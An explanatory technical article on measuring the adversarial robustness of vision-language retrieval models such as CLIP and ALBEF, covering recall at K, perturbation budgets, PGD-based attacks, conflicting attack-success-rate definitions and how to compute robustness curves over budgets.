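# Adversarial robustness of vision-language retrieval models under growing perturbation budgets

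## What do recall and a perturbation budget measure?

Image-text retrieval is the task of searching a large collection for the captions that describe a picture or the pictures that fit a caption. It is usually done with vision-language models, neural networks that learn from huge numbers of captioned images how well any picture fits any sentence. CLIP is the best known. As with image classifiers, an attacker can mislead these models by changing a photograph's pixels by tiny, carefully chosen amounts, which can push the right caption far down the ranking. Such a change is called an adversarial perturbation, and a model's resistance to it is called adversarial robustness. A test of robustness needs a limit on how much the attacker may change (the perturbation budget) and a score for how often the model still finds a right match (recall). Papers count attack success in such different ways that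 the same experiment can be reported as 54, 90 or 94.

### How the models rank

CLIP, which Radford and colleagues at OpenAI presented in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), consists of two networks that work separately. An image encoder turns the picture into a list of numbers and a text encoder does the same for the caption. A linear map then carries each list into one shared space and scales it to length 1. The results are embeddings, and with one network for each medium CLIP counts as a dual-encoder model (attack papers often write "aligned model"). The score of an image $I$ and a caption $T$ is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings:

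$$s(I,T)=\frac{e_I\cdot e_T}{\|e_I\|\,\|e_T\|}$$

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. To answer a query, the model computes this score for every candidate and sorts the candidates by score. The set of candidates is called the gallery.

Training uses batches of 32,768 image-caption pairs. It raises the cosine similarity of the true pairs and lowers that of the more than one billion possible mismatched pairs in each batch. The objective does not reward keeping an image's embedding stable when its pixels change slightly.

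A vision-language retrieval model can also classify images. It ranks sentences like "A photo of a dog", one for each class name, by how well they match the image, and the top sentence gives the predicted class. CLIP classifies 76.2% of ImageNet images correctly this way without training on ImageNet's labels. This accuracy doesn't directly measure retrieval, where the gallery holds thousands of captions, many of them similar, and several may be correct. The link between the two tasks matters because much of the method for measuring robustness comes from work on classifiers.

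A dual encoder compares picture and caption only at the end, through a single number. Fused models let the two interact earlier. ALBEF, the model of *Align before Fuse* (2021), also has separate image and text encoders, but adds a multimodal encoder that mixes image features into the text features at each of its layers and outputs the probability that the picture and caption match. Running that encoder on every pair would be slow (1,000 pictures and 5,000 captions make five million pairs), so ALBEF ranks in two steps. It scores all pairs by the similarity of their separate embeddings, keeps a shortlist for each query, and reorders only the shortlist by matching probability. BLIP, a later model, does the same. If an attack pushes a correct caption off the shortlist, the matching step cannot recover it, but a caption that only drops a few places within the shortlist may move back up.

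### Two directions and two test sets

In image-to-text retrieval, the model ranks a gallery of captions against a query image, so an attack on pixels alters the query and leaves the gallery clean. In text-to-image retrieval, the query is a caption and the gallery consists of images, so the attack alters the gallery instead. For this direction, *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (2025) perturbs every image in the gallery and leaves the query captions unchanged.

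Nearly all studies test on Flickr30k and COCO. Flickr30k has 31,783 photographs from Flickr with five captions each, and its test set has 1,000 images and 5,000 captions. COCO has 123,287 images with about five captions each, and its test set has 5,000 images and about 25,000 captions. Both test sets follow a division by Andrej Karpathy and Fei-Fei Li, which many papers call the "Karpathy split".

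An image query therefore has five correct captions, while a caption query has only one correct image. To make an image query fail, an attacker has to push all five captions down the ranking.

### Recall at K, and what guessing scores

Recall at K, or R@K, is the share of queries with at least one correct match among the top K results. *HADA* (2023), a paper on combining retrieval models, has it as a formula:

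$$R@K=\frac{1}{N_q}\sum_{q=1}^{N_q}\mathbf{1}(q,K)$$

Here $N_q$ is the number of queries, and $\mathbf{1}(q,K)$ equals 1 if a correct match for query $q$ appears in the top K and 0 otherwise. K is usually 1, 5 or 10. For search engines, "recall" normally means the share of all relevant items that the system finds. Here a query succeeds if just one of the five captions is in the top K, as *Dual Attention Networks for Multimodal Reasoning and Matching* (2016) states in its definition.

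A retrieved item counts as correct only if the dataset pairs it with the query. A caption written for another picture counts as wrong even if it fits perfectly. Hendriksen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) criticise this all-or-nothing matching in *Benchmark Granularity and Model Robustness for Image-Text Retrieval* because it ignores partial overlaps in meaning, and because the captions are often as generic as "a person walking a dog". So some of the results that R@1 counts as failures, with or without an attack, are sensible matches that the dataset doesn't pair.

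What would a model score by shuffling the gallery at random? For a Flickr30k caption query the answer is K/1,000, since one image in a thousand is right: 0.1% for R@1, 0.5% for R@5 and 1% for R@10. For an image query, five captions out of 5,000 are right, and the chance that at least one lands in the top K is

$$1-\binom{4995}{K}\Big/\binom{5000}{K}$$

which gives 0.1% at K = 1 and just under 1% at K = 10. The gallery is five times larger and has five times as many right answers, so the two directions come out almost equal. *Explain Images with Multimodal Recurrent Neural Networks* (2014) printed a row for random ranking on Flickr30k: 0.1, 0.6 and 1.1 for image-to-text, and 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0 for text-to-image. With 1,000 image queries, 1.1% is eleven hits where the formula expects ten, about what one random shuffle might produce. On COCO, with its larger gallery, chance is five times lower,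 roughly 0.02% for R@1 and 0.2% for R@10.

Chance-level recall is a reference point, but recall under attack can fall below it, even to zero, because an attacker works against the right answer instead of shuffling the results at random.

### The perturbation budget

An ordinary digital image stores each pixel as three values, for red, green and blue, and each value is a whole number from 0 to 255. Models usually divide by 255 first, so that values run from 0 to 1. Call the original image $v$ and the attacked image $v'$. The l-infinity norm of the perturbation is its largest change to any single value, and the budget $\epsilon$ caps it:

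$$\|v'-v\|_\infty=\max_i|v'_i-v_i|\le\epsilon$$

A budget of 4/255 lets the attacker move every value by up to four of the 256 levels, in either direction.

| Budget | Levels up or down | Share of the full range | Where a value of 120 may end up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 1 | 0.4% | 119 to 121 |
| 4/255 | 4 | 1.6% | 116 to 124 |
| 8/255 | 8 | 3.1% | 112 to 128 |
| 16/255 | 16 | 6.3% | 104 to 136 |

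Values near the ends of the scale have less room, because nothing goes below 0 or above 255.

The norm limits the size of each change but not the number of changes. An input of 224 by 224 pixels, common for CLIP, has 150,528 values, and the attacker may alter all of them at once. Even at 1/255, where each value can only stay the same or change by one, the number of possible images has about 72,000 digits, so a limit that sounds negligible still leaves a lot of room for search. The same $\epsilon$ is also not quite the same allowance for every model, because ALBEF takes inputs of 384 by 384 pixels, which have nearly three times as many values.

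Perturbation budgets vary between papers. *Towards Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Pre-training Models* (Zhang, Yi and Sang, 2022), an early study of attacks on CLIP and ALBEF, uses a budget of 2/255. *Towards Highly Transferable Vision-Language Attack via Semantic-Augmented Dynamic Contrastive Interaction* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses 8/255, so success rates from the two papers can't be meaningfully ranked together.

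### White-box and transfer attacks

The perturbation budget limits how much the attacker may change the image. Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about it, including its gradients, which show how each pixel value affects the score. An attacker without that access can send the model many queries and learn from the replies, or compute the perturbation on a different model, called the surrogate, and hope that it also works on the target. The second method is called a transfer attack.

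*VEAttack* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies one intermediate setting, in which the attacker has access only to the image encoder of a larger system. It attacks models that generate text, so its results do not measure retrieval. The setting is still realistic, because many of these models reuse CLIP's public encoder.

An attack's success can depend heavily on the attacker's access to the target model. In *Set-level Guidance Attack*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested retrieval on Flickr30k at 2/255 and reported the attack success rate (ASR), the share of queries that an attack makes fail. A standard image-only attack computed on the CLIP version with a Vision Transformer as image encoder had an ASR of 70.92% against that same model for image-to-text R@1. When they computed the attack on the CLIP version with an older convolutional encoder, its ASR against the Vision Transformer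 version was 1.10% at the same budget. A low ASR in a transfer test may reflect a poor surrogate and is weak evidence of the target's robustness.

Part of the difficulty is that each image has five captions. Lu and colleagues took perturbed images that matched none of their captions on ALBEF, the surrogate, and tested them on TCL, a fused model with the same architecture but different training. On TCL, 46.78% of those images matched one of their other captions when no caption had guided the attack, and 50.50% did when a single caption had.

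Lu and colleagues also let most of their attacks change one word of the caption, as much later work does. The results of these joint attacks therefore don't measure the effect of the image budget alone. Against the Vision Transformer version of CLIP, changing one word and no pixels gave 28.34%, and changing both the word and the pixels gave 79.75%.

### Two definitions of attack success

*On Success and Simplicity* (2026) defines ASR as the proportion of originally correct matches that no longer rank in the top K after the attack. This conditional ASR excludes queries that failed even without the attack. In *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks*, the rate for image queries is the percentage of all attacked images whose correct captions are missing from the top K. This all-query ASR also counts mistakes the model makes without an attack.

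Write $c$ for clean recall, $a$ for the conditional ASR, and $r$ for the share of all queries that the perturbation rescues, meaning that they failed before and succeed after. Then

$$R_{\text{attacked}}=c\,(1-a)+r$$

and the all-query ASR is $1-R_{\text{attacked}}$. Take a model with a clean R@1 of 60% and a conditional ASR of 90%. If no failed query is rescued, 6% recall remains, and the all-query ASR is 94%. Rescues do occur. In a text-to-image test, for instance, the perturbation may push down the wrong picture that had stood in first place. For a strong white-box attack they should be few.

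With clean R@1 at 60% and no rescues, the counts compare as follows:

| Conditional ASR | R@1 under attack | All-query ASR | Drop in R@1 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 40% | 0 |
| 10% | 54% | 46% | 6 |
| 50% | 30% | 70% | 30 |
| 90% | 6% | 94% | 54 |
| 100% | 0% | 100% | 60 |

The two definitions give similar rates for strong attacks but very different ones for weak attacks. Under the all-query definition, an attack that does nothing still scores 40%. Li and colleagues publish such rates for inputs without any attack, in a yes-or-no test of text-generating models (again, not retrieval). These rates reflect the models' ordinary errors and range from 3.46% for LLaVA-1.5-7B to 23.88% for GPT-5.

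Conditional attack success rate (ASR), which counts only the queries a model gets right before the attack, can make the model with lower recall under attack look more robust. A model with 90% clean recall and a conditional ASR of 90% has 9% recall under attack. A model with 60% clean recall and a conditional ASR of 88% has only 7.2%, despite its lower ASR.

It would help if papers always stated which version they use and then used it. *HQA-VLAttack* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes its metric as the all-query version, but its COCO results include a transfer attack on CLIP with an image-to-text ASR of 4.88% at R@1. Under the all-query definition, CLIP would have an R@1 of about 95% under attack, far above what it reaches on clean COCO images, so the numbers only make sense as conditional rates.

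In a targeted attack, success means making the model retrieve a particular wrong item. *Pay Less Attention to Function Words for Free Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2025) counts a success when the attacker's chosen text or image ranks in the top 1 or top 5. A targeted ASR of 30% at top 1 is compatible with almost any R@1 up to 70%. At top 5, the same ASR is compatible with any R@5, because the correct item can also be in the top five.

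Zhang and colleagues seem to use yet another convention. They report a success rate of 56.20% for an image-only attack on CLIP at R@1 (Flickr30k, image-to-text, 2/255), while Lu and colleagues report 70.92% for the same kind of attack. The attacks use different step sizes, which could explain some of the gap, but at R@10 the figures are almost identical, at 42.20% and 42.28%. This pattern would fit if Zhang and colleagues report the plain drop in recall, in percentage points, and Lu and colleagues report the conditional rate. Clean CLIP finds nearly every match at R@10, so dividing by clean recall changes almost nothing there, but it changes a lot at R@1. The rate Zhang and colleagues report for their joint attack on image and text also supports this reading. It rises from 73.80% at R@1 to 79.50% at R@5, although removing every correct caption from the top five is harder than removing one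 from first place. A drop in recall can rise this way because clean recall is higher at R@5, whereas an all-query ASR can never rise with K.

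## How does an attack lower recall within a fixed budget?

A perturbation budget defines a set of permitted images around the original. An attack searches that set for an image whose correct captions rank low or, in text-to-image retrieval, for an image that ranks low when its captions are the queries. Almost every attack on vision-language retrieval searches with projected gradient descent (PGD), and the attacks differ mainly in the quantity they optimise.

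### Projected gradient descent

PGD comes from work on image classifiers, where the attacker increases the loss, a number that measures how wrong the classifier's answer is. For retrieval, the attacker replaces the loss with an objective $J$ built from embeddings, such as the negative of the similarity between an image and its caption. A run goes like this:

1. Random start: add a random amount between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$ to every pixel value.
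2. Gradient: run the image through the encoder and compute how $J$ changes with each pixel value.
3. Signed step: move every value by the same amount $\alpha$ in the direction that increases $J$.
4. Projection: if a value is now more than $\epsilon$ from the original, set it back to the limit.
5. Clipping: if a value is below 0 or above 1, set it to 0 or 1.

The attacker repeats steps 2 to 5 a fixed number of times. With $\Pi_\epsilon$ for the projection, one round is

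$$v'_{t+1}=\mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\Big(\Pi_\epsilon\big(v'_t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla J(v'_t))\big)\Big)$$

Tao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *The Power of Decaying Steps*, relate PGD to two simpler methods. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step of size $\epsilon$ from the clean image. Its iterative version takes $T$ steps of size $\epsilon/T$, so it cannot leave the budget. PGD adds the random start and allows longer steps, so it needs the projection.

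For a small change $\delta$, an attack needs only the sign of the gradient when each pixel value has its own allowance of $\epsilon$. The objective rises by about $\sum_i g_i\delta_i$, where $g_i$ is the slope for pixel value $i$. Changing one value doesn't reduce the allowance for the others, so the sum is largest when every value changes by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the objective, for a total gain of $\epsilon\sum_i|g_i|$. Even tiny slopes add up across an image of 224 by 224 pixels, where changing every value by one level (1/255) lowers a similarity by 0.03 if the slopes average two ten-millionths per level in size.

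The random start matters most when the objective is the distance between the attacked embedding and the clean one. That distance is at its minimum, zero, at the clean image, so a search started there would have no gradient direction to follow.

Lu and colleagues use ten steps of 0.5/255 with a budget of 2/255. Together, the steps can move a pixel value by up to 5/255, which is enough to cross its entire permitted range of 4/255. With a budget of 8/255, the same steps could not reach every permitted value.

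APGD (Auto-PGD), which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced in 2020 for testing classifiers, sets the step size automatically. It starts with steps of twice the budget and checks at intervals whether the objective is still improving. If progress has stalled, it halves the step size and resumes from the best image found so far. It also adds momentum, so each step carries over part of the previous one.

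Tao and colleagues also shrink the steps, but separately for each pixel value. They were motivated by a transfer test on classifiers at 16/255, in which the success rate of iterative FGSM peaked at 37.1% after two iterations and fell to 15.5% after twenty. They attribute the drop to steps that never shrink. Overfitting to the surrogate could also explain the drop, since more iterations fit the perturbation more closely to that one model.

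### Objectives for retrieval

Recall is a poor target for a gradient search because it changes in jumps. Most small pixel changes leave the ranking unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Zhou, Niu and colleagues (2020) faced this problem in image-to-image search. In *Adversarial Ranking Attack and Defense*, they replaced ranks with distances between embeddings, which change smoothly. Attacks on vision-language models take much the same approach.

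The simplest objective moves the image embedding away from its clean position. With $e(v)$ for the embedding of image $v$, the attacker solves

$$\min_{v'}\ \cos\big(e(v'),e(v)\big)\qquad\text{or}\qquad \max_{v'}\ \|e(v')-e(v)\|_2^2$$

Mei and colleagues list both forms as basic attacks on an image encoder. Zhang and colleagues instead use the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. None of these attacks requires a caption, so an attacker can use them without knowing what people will search for.

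A more direct objective moves the image away from its matching captions $t_1,\dots,t_M$:

$$\min_{v'}\ \sum_{m=1}^{M}\cos\big(e(v'),e(t_m)\big)$$

Contrastive objectives also pull the image toward wrong captions. Li and colleagues draw captions $u_1,\dots,u_N$ at random from other pictures and solve

$$\min_{v'}\ \sum_{m=1}^{M}\cos\big(e(v'),e(t_m)\big)-\lambda\sum_{n=1}^{N}\cos\big(e(v'),e(u_n)\big)$$

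where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the wrong captions.

The extra term helps because ranking depends on the differences between similarities. Because embeddings have length 1, a wrong caption $u$ overtakes a correct caption $t$ exactly when $e(v')\cdot(e(u)-e(t))>0$. An attack that lowers the image's similarity to both captions by the same amount uses up budget without changing their order.

In an invented example, an image has four pixel values. Caption A, "a dog runs on a beach", is correct, while B, "a dog plays in the snow", and C, "a man repairs a bicycle", belong to other pictures. The table gives each caption's similarity to the clean image and how that similarity changes when one pixel value goes up by one level.

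| Caption | Clean similarity | Value 1 | Value 2 | Value 3 | Value 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 0.310 | +0.010 | −0.006 | +0.004 | −0.008 |
| B | 0.290 | +0.014 | +0.002 | −0.003 | −0.005 |
| C | 0.200 | −0.003 | +0.005 | +0.002 | −0.001 |

The attacker takes one signed step of one level. The step lowers values 1 and 3 and raises values 2 and 4 to push the image away from A. To push it away from A and toward B with equal weight, the step follows the difference between the two rows. It then raises value 1 instead of lowering it, because raising value 1 moves the image toward B more than toward A.

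| Caption | Clean | After a step away from A | After a step away from A and toward B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 0.310 | 0.282 | 0.302 |
| B | 0.290 | 0.276 | 0.304 |
| C | 0.200 | 0.205 | 0.199 |
| Ranking | A, B, C | A, B, C | B, A, C |

The first objective lowers A's score by 0.028, but B also mentions a dog, so its score falls by half as much and A stays in first place. The contrastive step lowers A's score by only 0.008 but puts B first, so the query fails at R@1. A second step away from A would also have put B first, at 0.262 to A's 0.254, but would have taken twice the budget.

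Li and colleagues choose their wrong captions at random because they want perturbations that transfer to other models. An attacker who only wants to lower R@1 on a known model would do better to target the highest-ranked wrong caption, which needs the smallest increase in similarity to outrank the correct one.

### Why R@10 and five captions make the attack harder

In the example, A is still second after the contrastive step, so the query would succeed at R@2. And if B were another correct caption for the same photo, the query would still succeed at R@1. Both points follow from the condition for failure in image-to-text retrieval:

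$$\max_{m}\ s(v',t_m)\;<\;s^{\text{wrong}}_{(K)}(v')$$

The left side is the similarity of the best correct caption, and the right side is the K-th highest similarity among the wrong ones.

A query fails at R@1 when one wrong caption scores above the best correct one, and at R@10 when ten do. The tenth-best wrong caption is less similar to the query than the best wrong one, so the attack must lower the similarity of the correct captions further to cause a failure at R@10. Every query that fails at R@10 also fails at R@1, but many fail only at R@1.

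Because the left side is a maximum, all five correct captions have to leave the top K. An objective that sums the five similarities doesn't quite match this condition, since the sum can fall a lot while the highest similarity barely changes.

Attacks push an image's captions down the ranking unevenly. Lu and colleagues measured the final ranks of each image's five captions in an experiment with ALBEF on Flickr30k. For two attacks that used at most one caption as guidance, the best-placed caption had an average rank of around 600 out of 5,000, while the worst-placed averaged about 2,200 for one attack and 2,400 for the other. An average rank of 600 is far outside the top ten, but for some images the best caption stayed at the top.

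Zhou and colleagues also found, using images of handwritten digits, that an attack lowers one chosen result further than it lowers ten at once. They perturbed the query with a very large budget of 0.3, about 77 of the 256 levels. On average, a single gallery image fell from the top 0.5% of the ranking to 8.6%, while ten targeted together fell only to 4.8%. Their objective also included a term to keep other relevant results in place, which probably weakened the attack in both cases.

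### Query images and gallery images

Zhou and colleagues distinguish query attacks, which alter the query image, from candidate attacks, which alter an image in the gallery. In their product search example, someone who intercepts a shopper's photo can alter the query, while a seller might alter a product image so that it ranks higher.

In the candidate attack, the perturbed image should rank low (or high) for a whole set of queries $Q$. To lower it, they minimise

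$$\sum_{q\in Q}\sum_{x\in X}\big[d(q,x)-d(q,c)\big]_+$$

Here $c$ is the perturbed image, $X$ is the gallery, $d$ is the distance between embeddings, and $[z]_+$ is $z$ if positive and 0 otherwise. The term for a gallery image $x$ is positive while $c$ is closer to the query than $x$ is, and zero once $x$ is closer. Only gallery images that still rank below $c$ therefore affect the search, so this objective follows the ranking more closely than a plain sum of similarities does.

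*Adversarial Attack and Defense in Deep Ranking* (2021) tests rank-lowering attacks only on candidates in the top 1% of a query's ranking, since an attacker gains little by demoting an item that is already far down. It scores these attacks by average rank, which can change when recall does not. In a gallery of 5,000, for example, a fall from 25th to 250th place greatly changes an item's rank but has no effect on R@10.

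Studies of vision-language models differ in how much of the gallery they perturb:

| Work | Task | Perturbed | Rest of the gallery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, query attack | Image to image | The query | Clean |
| Zhou and colleagues, candidate attack | Image to image | One gallery image | Clean |
| *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* | Image to text | The query image | Clean captions |
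| *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* | Text to image | Every gallery image | Nothing left clean |
| Zhang and colleagues; Lu and colleagues, image-only attacks | Text to image | Gallery images | Not stated in the attack settings |

The settings for the last row don't specify whether the attack perturbs the competing images as well as the correct one, which can change the result. For example, the runner-up for "a dog runs on a beach" might be another beach photo with a similar caption. If the attack pushes that photo away from its own caption, the photo will probably score lower for this query too, which helps the correct image keep its place. The two set-ups also assume different attackers, because someone who uploads one photo controls only that image, while perturbing all 1,000 images in the Flickr30k test set requires control of the whole collection.

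In text-to-image retrieval, each of a picture's five captions is a separate query, so a perturbed picture can fail for three captions and succeed for two. In image-to-text retrieval, the same picture would count as a success. This is one likely reason that Lu and colleagues' image-only PGD attack on CLIP reached 78.61% at R@1 for text-to-image and 70.92% for image-to-text.

### From Co-Attack to the attacks of 2026

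Zhang and colleagues introduced Co-Attack in 2022 because separate attacks on image and caption can work against each other. If both embeddings move in the same direction, the pair may match as well as before. Co-Attack therefore makes the changes one after the other. It starts with the caption, where gradient steps don't work well because words are discrete. A language model suggests ten replacements for a word, and the attack keeps the one that moves the caption furthest from its original meaning, as measured by the embedding. PGD then searches for an image $v'$ that is far from both the clean image and the changed caption $t'$:

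$$\max_{v'}\ \mathcal{L}\big(e(v'),e(v)\big)+\beta\,\mathcal{L}\big(e(v'),e(t')\big)$$

$\mathcal{L}$ is the KL divergence and $\beta$ is 3, though any value from 1 to 5 gave comparable results. For fused models such as ALBEF, the attack can instead push the multimodal encoder's embedding of the changed pair away from that of the original pair.

Co-Attack uses a single caption per image. The Set-level Guidance Attack (SGA), which Lu and colleagues published in 2023, uses about five captions and resizes the image to five scales, from half to one and a half times its original size. It first changes each caption so that it matches the image less well. Then it looks for one perturbation that moves the image away from all the changed captions at all scales:

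$$\min_{v'}\ \sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\cos\big(e(g(v',s_i)),\,e(t'_m)\big)$$

where $g(v',s_i)$ is the attacked image resized by the factor $s_i$. Finally, it changes the original caption again, this time to move it away from the attacked image.

Using more image scales and using more captions both help the perturbation transfer to other models. In a transfer test with ALBEF as the surrogate, SGA's attack success rate was 34.04% with one scale and 45.94% with five. It rose from 40.04% with one caption to 45.52% with two, and the other three captions added almost nothing.

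By the time of SGA, white-box attacks that change both image and text succeeded on nearly every query, and Liu and colleagues (2026) report a 100% success rate for their own white-box attack on the Vision Transformer version of CLIP. Most newer work therefore tries to improve transfer to other models. In *MAA*, Zhang, Bai and Huang (2025) enlarge the image and slide a crop window across it in steps small enough to cover the borders between the Vision Transformer's input patches. They then push the features of all crops away from the clean ones at several layers of the network, reasoning that early layers differ less between models.

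Two other attacks from 2025 use no captions. *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* adds a term that changes the encoder's attention, the weights that determine how much each patch draws on the others. This term adds little for retrieval. On Flickr30k at 2/255, the image-to-text ASR at R@1 was 99.26% with the embedding term alone, 89.82% with the attention term alone, and 99.14% with both. For comparison, the paper reports 94.11% for an image-only version of SGA, but its own attack ran for 250 iterations and SGA normally runs for ten, so the gap may have little to do with the objective.

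Mei and colleagues target patch tokens, the vectors that a Vision Transformer computes for each patch, instead of the class token, a vector that summarises the picture. This suits the text-generating models they study, which use the patch tokens. CLIP's retrieval score depends only on the class token, so attacking patch tokens is of little use against CLIP. There is no general rule for fused models. Lu and colleagues found that attacking all tokens worked better on ALBEF (62.46% against 52.45% for the class token alone), but that attacking the class token alone worked much better on TCL, which has the same architecture (77.87% against 45.10% for all tokens).

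The 2026 attack by Li and colleagues combines the contrastive objective with repeated rounds. Co-Attack and SGA change text and image only once or twice, whereas this attack keeps alternating between them, so each update uses the latest version of the other. Lu and colleagues had earlier found that one extra round raised SGA's transfer ASR from 45.42% to 48.37% but doubled the computation. Li and colleagues also vary the inputs more, with random crops, rotations and brightness changes for images, and pairs of captions joined into one. The printed update adds the gradient of a loss that the attack is supposed to minimise, so a reimplementation may need to flip the sign. The embedding loss in *Attacking Attention* has a similar error and, as printed, would pull the image back toward its clean position.

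Techniques that improve transfer can weaken a white-box attack. When Lu and colleagues added momentum to Co-Attack on ALBEF, the transfer ASR against TCL rose from 15.21% to 25.40%, but the white-box ASR against ALBEF fell from 77.16% to 64.86%. A white-box test that uses the attack that transfers best can therefore make a model look more robust than it is.

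## How is recall measured as a function of the budget?

Researchers plot a robustness curve, with the perturbation budget on the horizontal axis and performance under attack on the vertical one, because an attack success rate at 2/255 doesn't show how the same model would do at 1/255 or 4/255. The classifier version of this curve needs only small changes for image-to-text retrieval. Adapting it to text-to-image retrieval is harder, because many attacked images can compete in the same ranking.

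### From distances to a curve

Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, defined the curve of a classifier $f$ as the share of inputs $x$, with true class $y$, that some permitted change turns into an error:

$$r(\epsilon)=P\big(\exists\,x':\ \|x'-x\|\le\epsilon\ \text{ and }\ f(x')\neq y\big)$$

This version plots the error rate, which starts at its value on unperturbed inputs and rises as the budget grows. Most later work plots accuracy, which falls. The same paper also defines a margin curve, which starts at zero because it counts every input whose predicted class can change, whether or not the original prediction was right.

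*How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020) shows that the curve can also be read as a distribution of distances. Each input lies some shortest distance from an image that the model gets wrong, and the curve gives the number of inputs whose distance is at most $\epsilon$. Risse et al. found that 12 of 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three machine learning conferences in 2019 and 2020 gave results for a single budget, and only five examined the budget extensively. Results for a single budget can mislead, particularly because the curves of two models may cross.

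For image-to-text retrieval, the distance to the nearest error becomes the critical budget of a query, the smallest budget at which an attacker can make the query fail:

$$\epsilon^*_K(q)=\min\big\{\|v'-v\|_\infty:\ \text{no correct caption ranks in the top } K \text{ for } v'\big\}$$

Recall at a budget is then the share of queries whose critical budget is larger:

$$R@K(\epsilon)=\frac{1}{N_q}\sum_{q}\mathbf{1}\big[\epsilon^*_K(q)>\epsilon\big]$$

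A query that fails without an attack has a critical budget of zero, so the curve starts at clean recall. The query also counts as a failure at every budget, since the attacker can always leave the image unchanged. A perturbation that happens to make such a query succeed therefore doesn't raise the curve, although it can slightly raise the recall that a paper measures on a fixed set of attacked images.

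The critical budget depends on K, as the invented photo of a dog on a beach shows. Its correct caption A led the wrong caption B by 0.020 and the wrong caption C by 0.110. Changing all four pixel values by one level can shrink the lead over B by at most 0.022 and the lead over C by at most 0.033. If the slopes stay constant, B overtakes A at 0.020/0.022, or about 0.9 levels, and C can overtake A at 0.110/0.033, or about 3.3 levels. The step that lifts C past A also keeps B ahead of A, so A falls to third. In whole levels, the critical budget is therefore 1/255 for R@1 and 4/255 for R@2.

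### Why measured recall is an upper bound

The true recall curve can never rise as the budget grows, because the attacker can still use every image allowed under a smaller budget. For example, every image within 2/255 of the original is also within 4/255.

A real attack tries only a tiny fraction of the permitted images. If it succeeds at distance $d$, the critical budget is at most $d$, but if it fails, a better attack might still succeed. Measured recall is therefore an upper bound on true recall, and a curve that stays high may reflect a weak attack. A lower bound would need a proof that no permitted image makes the query fail. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) notes that such proofs are often computationally infeasible even for classifiers of modest size.

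Measured curves can rise when a tester runs the attack afresh at each budget. Carlini and colleagues treat a success rate that falls as the budget grows as a sign of a flawed attack. Small rises in recall can also come from an unlucky random start. The remedy is to keep every successful image and reuse it at all larger budgets, where it is still permitted. In this invented test of five queries, "fails" means that the attack made the query fail:

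| Query | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | Smallest success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | holds | fails | fails | fails | 2/255 |
| 2 | holds | fails | holds | fails | 2/255 |
| 3 | holds | holds | holds | fails | 8/255 |
| 4 | fails | fails | holds | fails | 1/255 |
| 5 | holds | holds | fails | holds | 4/255 |
| Recall, separate runs | 80% | 40% | 60% | 20% | |
| Recall, successes kept | 80% | 40% | 20% | 0% | |

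When the attack runs are scored separately, recall falsely appears to rise at 4/255. Carrying forward the lowest recall would replace the rise with a flat 40%, but carrying forward the successful attacks on each query lowers recall to 20%, because each run found retrieval failures that the other missed.

Reusing perturbations works only from smaller budgets to larger ones. *Beyond Random Starts* (2026), which studies attacks on vision-language models but not retrieval, tried to adapt perturbations made for 16/255 to a budget of 8/255. Neither halving every change nor cutting off the part above 8/255 preserved their effect. A tester who has results for 16/255 therefore still has to run new attacks for 8/255.

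### Sweeps, searches and minimum-norm attacks

The simplest way to compute a curve is a sweep, which runs a separate attack at each budget. *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) includes a sweep for retrieval on Flickr30k, in which attack success at R@1 generally grows with the size of the perturbation. The attack uses universal perturbations, which apply the same pattern to every image. Computing a separate perturbation for each image could lower recall further at the same budget, so a sweep like this gives a loose upper bound on recall.

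A sweep also has to scale the attack's step size with the budget. If the steps are too short for the larger budgets, the recall curve could flatten for that reason alone.

A tester can also search for each query's critical budget instead of using the same budgets for every query. Carlini and colleagues recommend a binary search, as do Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019) in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of attacks on image classifiers, describes the steps in detail. The search starts at one level (1/255) and doubles the budget after a failure or halves it after a success. Once it has one budget that fails and one that succeeds, it keeps testing the midpoint between them. For example, an attack that fails at 1, 2 and 4 levels and succeeds at 8 would next run at 6, and then at 5 or 7. These six runs are enough to find the critical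 budget to a whole level.

AttackBench allows ten runs per image and 2,000 passes through the model in total, counting forward and backward passes separately, or about 100 gradient steps per run. If the attack fails at a budget where it could have succeeded, the search moves to larger budgets and returns too large a value, so the result is still an upper bound on the smallest budget that works.

Minimum-norm attacks fold the search into a single run. Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, alternate between a gradient step on the image and an adjustment of the budget. Their loss $L$ is the model's score for the correct class minus its highest score for a wrong one, so it is negative exactly when the attack has succeeded. For retrieval, $L$ becomes the lead of the best correct caption over the K-th best wrong one.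 With the l-infinity norm, the attack on an image then goes as follows:

1. Start at the clean image with a budget of zero.
2. Until the first success, set the budget to the size of the current perturbation plus $L/\sum_i|g_i|$, where $g_i$ is the slope of $L$ for pixel value $i$. This is the same estimate that gave 0.9 levels for the dog photo.
3. After a success, record the image if it is the closest so far, and shrink the budget by a small percentage.
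4. If the image stops being a success, enlarge the budget by a small percentage.
5. Make these percentages smaller over time, so that the search settles near the point where the query just fails.

The run returns the smallest successful distance for each query. Sorting these distances gives recall at every budget without another attack.

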